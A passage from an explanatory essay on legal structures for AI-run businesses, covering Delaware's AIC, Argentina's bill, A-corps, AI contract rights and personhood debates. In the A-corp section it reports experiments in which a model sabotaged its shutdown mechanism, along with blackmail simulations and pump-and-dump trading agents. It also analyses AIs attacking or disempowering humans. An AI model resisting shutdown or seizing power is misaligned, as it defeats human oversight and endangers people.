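The duty to add capital may matter more than these exceptions. A member must keep contributing "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce this. Because the fourth condition counts liabilities, every new debt can increase what the member has to contribute. Read literally, the duty makes the member cover the entire shortfall. But the shield protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions, and most of the shield's value depends on how it does so.

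### The heater business as an AIC

Suppose the user in the heater example forms an LLC, which becomes the member of an AIC and gives it the $100,000. Suppose also the secretary of state has set the minimum capital at $25,000. If the AI agent then orders $150,000 of heaters on credit, and they are worth their price, the AIC has $250,000 in assets and $150,000 in debts, so it comfortably meets the fourth and fifth conditions.

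Then a faulty heater causes a $400,000 injury, and the remaining stock becomes worthless. Since AICs can deal only with entities, the buyer is a small firm and the injured person is one of its employees, who never saw the AIC's disclosures. As before, the manufacturer pays nothing and there is no insurance.

If the liability shield holds, the two creditors share the AIC's $100,000 as they would with an ordinary LLC, and about $122,700 of the supplier's bill and $327,300 of the employee's loss go unpaid. If the creditors can enforce the duty to add capital, the member must pay the remaining $450,000, plus $25,000 if it also has to restore the AIC's minimum capital. But the member is itself an LLC, so a second liability shield protects the user's savings and house. The applicant must prove that it too is adequately capitalized, so the LLC might have some assets for the creditors to collect.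 They would recover much more if the member were an established company with $10 million in the bank that was using an AIC for a side project.

The supplier would at least know whom to sue. A public certificate would name the AIC's member and registered agent, a local representative who accepts legal papers and keeps contact details for a human acting for the member. If the user vanished, the supplier could still serve the lawsuit and claim the $100,000.

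### The dispute over the shield

Law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give its owner the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026) in *Alternative Entities*. Two reasons for doubt are the duty to add capital and the fact that the draft leaves members liable under other law for their own conduct, such as carelessly choosing or supervising an AI agent. Jenkins has the opposite worry and asks why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", a reference to the hostile AI in the Terminator films. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also considers the liability shield too generous and thinks its supporters have not adequately justified it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

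Zeberkiewicz replied that an AIC is "like any limited liability company", and that businesses would join the sandbox for the liability shield. The heater figures support the comparison, but an ordinary LLC already provides that shield, so it is a weak reason to join. The more distinctive benefits are the waivers and the clear rule that an AI agent can manage the company. When asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a real company would try it.

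Supporters also argue that Delaware cannot wait. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the proposal, said that AI agents are already making transactions without anyone clearly accountable for mistakes. His example was Morgan Stanley giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. But an investment bank has to know who its clients are, so the people behind those agents should not be hard to trace. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez warn that without a lawful home, autonomous commerce will move offshore and "beyond the reach of any court". Some legitimate businesses might prefer Delaware to an anonymous foreign network, but an operator who wants to hide would be unlikely to apply to a programme that requires names, criminal records and proof of capital.

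On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement related to the proposal. Comer warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. TechSpot reported two days later that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

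It is reasonable to ask about industry's role in the framework, since Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing it. The company's founder and the official who would administer the programme and set the minimum capital co-wrote the Fortune article promoting AICs. Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Company taxes and fees already bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. At $1,000 each, 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million, so it would take a very large number of them to make a noticeable difference.

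Quinn raises a separate concern about secrecy. Under the draft, Delaware's Freedom of Information Act would not cover records that applicants and participants submit. Officials could share them with other agencies, and the committee would have to publish a final report, but outsiders could not check its conclusions against the underlying records. This secrecy fits poorly with the sponsors' promise to test AI commerce "in daylight". The report is due within six months of the last test, but the whole act expires 36 months after enactment. If Delaware took the full six months allowed to launch the programme, the report's deadline could fall after the act had expired.

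### Argentina's non-human corporation

President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill in May 2026 that would go further than Delaware's. It would let AI agents or robots run a "non-human corporation" that signs contracts, holds assets and needs no human shareholders. The bill was before Congress in early July, when Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that it relies on people more than Milei's description suggests.

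The most autonomous version resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on rules written into blockchain software. Even this version needs two human roles. One is a legal representative, who would bind the corporation whenever an act requires a person's signature. This role restores the human signatory whom Suleyman kept in his test and Hadfield removed. Signing for a company does not normally make someone liable for its debts, so creditors could deal with the representative but might have no person to collect from.

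The other role is promoter. According to legal analyses that Stanciuc cites, a promoter has unlimited liability for the corporation's "obligations at formation". The result in the heater example depends largely on what "at formation" covers. Company law in many countries makes promoters liable for what they sign before a company exists, and the Argentine rule may cover only those debts. If so, and the AI agent orders the heaters after formation, the promoter owes nothing. With no shareholders or insurance to pay them, the creditors can collect only the corporation's $100,000, and $450,000 goes unpaid, as it would if Delaware's shield held.

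If the order was part of setting up the business, the promoter would owe the supplier whatever the corporation could not pay. The supplier would be paid in full, but the injured customer would still be missing about $327,300, because the promoter would not be liable for an injury that came after the setup. Under Argentina's bill, the promoter would have to cover the whole loss only if liable for every later debt, and few people would accept that role for a business they cannot control.

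### Many small companies running on one model

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that minimum capital requirements could easily fail as a safeguard, because AI entities cost almost nothing to create and an owner can divide a business among many of them, putting little money in each. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) reproduces the abstract of his paper, which analyses AI personhood as a form of limited liability and examines when owners and developers would still take enough care.

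Suppose the heater business has paid its supplier and still has $100,000 when the injury occurs. As one company, it can pay a quarter of the $400,000 claim. If the user had split the business into ten companies with $10,000 each, only the company that sold the faulty heater would be liable. The injured person would get $10,000, and the other nine companies would keep their $90,000.

The result is different if each of the ten companies also owes the supplier $15,000 for heaters. The supplier can collect $10,000 from each of the nine that injured nobody, and receives about $90,400 in total, compared with $27,300 from a single company. The injured person gets about $9,600, compared with $72,700. Dividing the business therefore shifts about $63,100 of the loss from the supplier, who could have refused credit, to the injured person, who had no chance to negotiate.

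Owners were dividing their businesses among several companies long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. New York's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make him personally liable. AI agents would make such arrangements cheaper, since each new company would not need its own manager.

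Zucca is also concerned that many AI entities will run on the same underlying model. Ten human shopkeepers are unlikely to miss the same recall notice in the same week, but ten copies of an AI agent might. If each company then injured one person, the claims would total $4 million, and the companies' combined $100,000 would cover 2.5% of that. Insurance works best when claims arrive independently, because premiums from many policyholders can then cover the losses of a few, but a shared defect produces all the claims at once.

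The developer is best placed to prevent a shared defect, but Zucca says current law makes developers bear only a small fraction of the harm. Zucca compares this to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells the risk to investors. The developer passes the risk to future victims, who cannot set a price for taking it. Securitization rules require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk. In the heater example, 5% of the unpaid $3.9 million would be $195,000. Zucca argues that for developers to take efficient care, they would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the businesses using their models cannot pay. Developers should bear the full harm that their defects cause if nobody can observe how much safety work they do.

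A higher capital requirement may not solve this. Insurance regulation uses a 99.5% standard, under which a company must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 300 years could fall outside that standard, and a developer who prevented it would then get no reduction in required capital. Zucca therefore recommends judging capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether companies stay solvent.

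Zucca would also combine the liability of entities under common control, so the injured person in the first example could claim against all $100,000. Delaware's draft has some protection against splitting. Each business idea needs a separate application, the committee could reject ten near-identical ones, and the annual tax on ten AICs would equal a tenth of their capital. If one LLC were the member of all ten, the duty to add capital might also let a creditor reach the LLC's stakes in the other nine. A user could avoid that by using a separate LLC as the member of each AIC. The committee's scrutiny would also end if Delaware made AICs generally available.

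The larger omission in the Delaware draft is developers, whose liability it leaves to existing law. Zucca would make them liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is closer to Zucca's proposal on liability, but it does not require manufacturers to set money aside.

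## The A-corp and contract rights for AI agents, and the case against them

Delaware's draft bill gives each AIC an AI agent as its manager. But an AI agent may hand parts of a job to copies of itself or to other companies' models, many of which stop running within minutes. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law cannot govern AI agents until it can tell them apart. They propose the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have gone further, proposing that AIs own property themselves, to give them less reason to fight humans.

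### Telling copied agents apart

Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a model from another company, and sends cheap open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The probing agents stopped running long ago. According to the logs, a particular build of the original model approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it.

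The FBI first needs to know which human was behind that build. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity, and Hadfield's identifier scheme is one way to provide it. "Thick" identity means sorting the software into separate agents, each with stable and coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the one that misbehaved. Arbel and colleagues want both, because even a careful user cannot predict or watch everything an AI agent does, and making that user pay would prevent little harm. They compare relying on thin identity alone to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee.

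They use imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the sorting has to follow goals. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. If both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna can take the punishment and pass her money to Betty before a court seizes it, so the law should treat them as one agent.

Copies of an AI model could resemble either pair of twins. A copy whose goal is for users to get help, no matter who provides it, can trust another copy with its money, but a copy whose goal is to provide the help itself would compete with the other copy. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers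 told them in the prompt that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to their copies.

### How an A-corp would work

1. A human forms the A-corp, puts money into it, and discloses their ownership. Any later change of owner takes effect only once it is on the public record.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.
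3. The owner gives an AI manager a private key, which is a secret code for signing the A-corp's decisions. The law ignores anything the A-corp supposedly does without a valid signature.
4. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other AI agents. One token might let an agent read network settings, and another might let it spend up to $100.
5. A bank or supplier checks each signature against a national registry, which the paper expects to take a fraction of a second. A transaction beyond a token's limits fails, like a card payment over the credit limit.
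6. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the signature to the token, the manager's key, the A-corp and its owner. The injured party can sue the A-corp.

These checks would settle some of the disputes about authority that arise under current law. If the AI agent in the heater example had a token with a $50,000 limit, its $150,000 order would fail before the supplier shipped anything. If the token allowed the order, the A-corp could not later argue that the agent had exceeded its authority.

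The A-corp's AI manager must decide which agents to trust, so outsiders don't have to work out which copies share the A-corp's goals. The manager has reason to be careful, because an agent with full access and different goals could spend the A-corp's money on those goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money and computing power, and those that survive to behave like single agents with coherent goals, however many copies they contain.

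The owner would normally have limited liability, although Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. They don't expect owners to create an A-corp for every copy of an AI, because registration and capital cost money. They point out that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T has to staff its subsidiaries, unlike the owner of an A-corp, and Zucca's analysis suggests that AI companies could find it profitable to split even if each resulting company must hold some capital.

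Arbel and colleagues also think voluntary adoption will not be enough, since pedestrians cannot choose which AI-driven car hits them and money launderers prefer anonymous partners. They would eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant public dealings. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, and those that did not might share liability for any harm the agent caused.

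### Whether penalties would deter an AI agent

A fine deters a human employee because the employee wants to keep the money. Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine could also deter an AI agent that has no feelings about money, because the agent needs resources to reach its goals and computing power to run at all. They point out that AI agents already respond to costs and obstacles, for example by moving a task to the cloud when the local hardware is slow.

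Their direct evidence on legal penalties is thin. They built a website where readers can change the penalties in a simulation and see how language models respond, but the paper reports no results from it. The paper also cites simulations in which models attempted blackmail, and trading agents that developed pump-and-dump schemes (buying an asset, driving up its price and selling) without anyone asking them to. These examples support the claim that AI agents pursue goals their users didn't choose, but don't show that the risk of a lawsuit would have stopped the agents.

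Even an agent that responds perfectly to incentives may take too much risk if it has little to lose. Suppose a safety check on the heaters costs $5,000 and removes a 1% chance of a $2 million injury. The check is worth doing, because it prevents $20,000 of harm on average. But an A-corp with $100,000 can lose only that amount, so skipping the check costs it an average of $1,000. It will pay for the check only if going out of business would also cost it at least $400,000 in future earnings.

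Competition may make this worse, because 99 of every 100 A-corps that skip the check save $5,000 and have no accident. An A-corp can therefore be coherent and profitable while others bear its risks. Higher capital requirements or compulsory insurance would help, but a legislature could impose either on the human owner without creating A-corps.

### Contract rights as a way to keep the peace

An A-corp's property ultimately belongs to its human owners. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future AIs that can carry out long-term plans as well as humans can and that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want. It argues that such AIs and humans would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does. Attacking here means permanently disempowering or destroying the other side.

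The payoffs below are illustrative, and the dilemma depends only on their order. The humans' payoff comes first in each pair.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI holds back, humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

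Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by letting AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. An AI with all three rights could agree to do research for a fee, keep the fee, and sue anyone who took it. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to suffer needless harm, like those some animals have, would do little because, unlike trade, it gives neither side anything to gain from the other's survival.

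Suppose each deal adds 0.2 to each side's payoff, and a war would end all trade. If both sides expect six deals, peace is worth 4.2, compared with 4 for a surprise attack. Peace is then stable if both sides expect it, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. With six deals, each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 83% likely to do the same. With fifteen deals, peace is worth 6 and the threshold falls to a third. Contract rights therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and they work better when both sides expect many future deals.

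That future depends on courts being willing to rule against humans, for example by ordering a company to pay an AI, and on voters tolerating such rulings. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% said advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. An AI that expected the next legislature to repeal its rights would have little reason to rely on them.

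An A-corp would not solve this problem. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might pay out all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay the AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the company's assets on their own goals. But the owner could stop paying at any time, so this would protect the AIs much less than the property rights Salib and Goldstein propose.

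The sides must also expect to keep dealing with each other. If both know which deal will be the last, neither gains anything from peace after it, and this can remove their reason to cooperate in earlier deals too. AI companies replace their models often, so a model may expect only a few months of trade. Anthropic has committed to preserving retired models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. But a stored model cannot earn or spend anything.

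The argument is hardest to make for an AI that can win easily. If it would get 10 from an attack whatever humans did, it would need to expect 35 deals for peace to be worth as much. Each deal might also be worth less to it as it got better at the work humans sell. It could still gain by buying some things from people while it did more valuable work, but it might gain more by taking their land and energy. Trade could also make an attack easier by giving the AI resources. Arbel and colleagues reply to a similar worry about A-corps that lawful wealth can be seen and seized, and that other AIs that profit from trade would have reason to resist an attacker. Both replies assume that the attacker is not yet stronger than everyone else combined.

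### Legal duties without personhood

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) proposes putting legal duties directly on AI agents without making them persons. A human employee told to break the law might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but a perfectly obedient AI agent would comply with a user's illegal order. O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to design AI agents for high-stakes uses, such as government work, to refuse orders that violate important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. These agents would not need to own property or be able to sue.

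A legislature can impose duties on AI agents without granting them rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing the mix of rights and duties to suit the problem. An AI agent with no assets cannot pay a fine, so its duties have to work mainly through training and through rules about which agents people may deploy.

In the heater example, a law-following agent would refuse an instruction to sell recalled stock, which is better for the customer than a lawsuit after the injury. But if the agent missed the recall notice, the customer would still need a human, a company or an insurer to pay. Refusal is also harder when the law is unclear, as it often is for an agent pricing goods in several countries.

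The proposal also depends on the training succeeding. Arbel and colleagues want outside penalties partly because developers cannot yet reliably give AI agents the intended goals. They suggest combining the two approaches by training agents inside A-corps, so that the agents learn to respond to legal penalties before deployment.

### The case for keeping a human responsible

In an abstract in Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents. Older nonhuman persons worked because the law could find, question, prosecute and replace the humans who acted for them. New Zealand's Whanganui River, for example, has been a legal person since 2017 and acts through two people, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori groups with interests in the river. If either neglects the role, someone else can take over.

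Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into three groups: those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with nobody identifiable behind them. She tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability on each group. All five fail for the third group because there is no one to hold liable. Treating such an agent as a legal person would give plaintiffs a defendant to name, but not a representative, assets or a way to stop the agent.

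Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's lifetime, and suspension. The trucking rules show how the financial layer could work without making the agent a legal person. An American firm that hauls ordinary freight between states generally needs at least $750,000 of liability coverage for its heavy trucks.

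Supporters of the A-corp can reply that, unlike bare personhood, it comes with a named owner and assets, and a court can dissolve it. Their proposal and Rajagopalan's both rely on registration, so an operator who doesn't register is a problem for both. The two sides disagree about whether penalties must reach the AI agent itself. Thick identity adds little if an insurer can estimate what an agent is likely to do and charge its user accordingly. If agents become too unpredictable for insurers to price, Rajagopalan's system could still compensate victims, but users would have to pay very high premiums or stop using the agents.

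In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) also rejects the comparison with companies. He argues that a company's decisions ultimately trace back to people, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers, who could use the system's personhood to avoid blame. He thinks legislatures could grant AI personhood but should not do so now. His position still leaves room for something like an A-corp, because he would allow company structures for AI systems if needed, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and follows ordinary company law.

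Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, object to AI-run companies even when the law treats only the company, not the AI, as a person. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood. They call a company run entirely by AI a machine corporation, or M-corp. One of their concerns, as Markovic (2026) explains in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, is that nobody in an M-corp can go to prison. An M-corp considering whether to break a rule therefore need only compare the expected profit with the expected fine, whereas a human-run firm must also consider the risk of jail.

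Copying would also weaken fines. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps that register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the action in court and moves assets to its other companies and to new ones it forms. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, because the evidence might be in millions of documents of AI reasoning, some of which people cannot read. State bans on AI personhood would not help, since an M-corp is legally an ordinary company.

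Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national registry of AI agents, a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read, and more liability for developers of opaque agents. International anti-money-laundering standards could keep M-corps from using banks. But Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one country can restrict companies formed in another, or how to stop people from renting out their names as the responsible human.

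An A-corp would meet part of this demand, because its owner is on record and can go to prison for ordering a crime. But if the AI agents commit fraud without the owner's knowledge, the owner may not be guilty of any crime. The control rule is meant for that situation, but Arbel and colleagues argue that close monitoring can use up everything a user gains by delegating, and a manager who approves thousands of decisions a day may not really control the company. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, takes a narrower approach. It prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Injured people do not have to prove that anyone controlled each decision, but they still have to find the defendant.

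*Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) adds that rights tend to spread. Companies have gained many over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that runs a company could use them all. AIs could also argue for more rights, and if they ever gained the vote, copies would soon outnumber human voters. A supporter of limited personhood can answer that a legislature can grant AIs the power to make contracts but withhold the vote. That answer is strong on voting but weaker on political spending, because the Supreme Court extended that right to companies in 2010 by striking down a restriction Congress had passed.

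In reply to fears of human disempowerment, Arbel and colleagues argue that without A-corps, a few AI companies may well collect most of the gains from automation. Governments could also tax A-corps and ban them from critical industries. But governments can already tax and regulate AI companies, so this reply is better support for the claim that A-corps are compatible with human control than for the claim that they would increase it.

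### Personhood for an AI's own sake

A separate argument for personhood is that some AIs might deserve it for their own welfare, whatever its effects on commerce or safety. Hoel and Aguirre answer that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad, which they think current AI systems are unlikely to have. They would build AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, go further and argue that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives comparable weight to two moral powers, a sense of justice and the ability to form and revise a view of what is good. It concludes that current AI systems lack them but future ones will probably have them. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights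 Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, warns that it could be catastrophic either to sacrifice important human interests for machines that have no interests or to gravely mistreat real persons. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that full rights need not rule out safety measures. In their view, American law would let the government require an off-switch even for an AI with a right to exist, as long as the shutdown was reversible and saved the system's weights and state. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.
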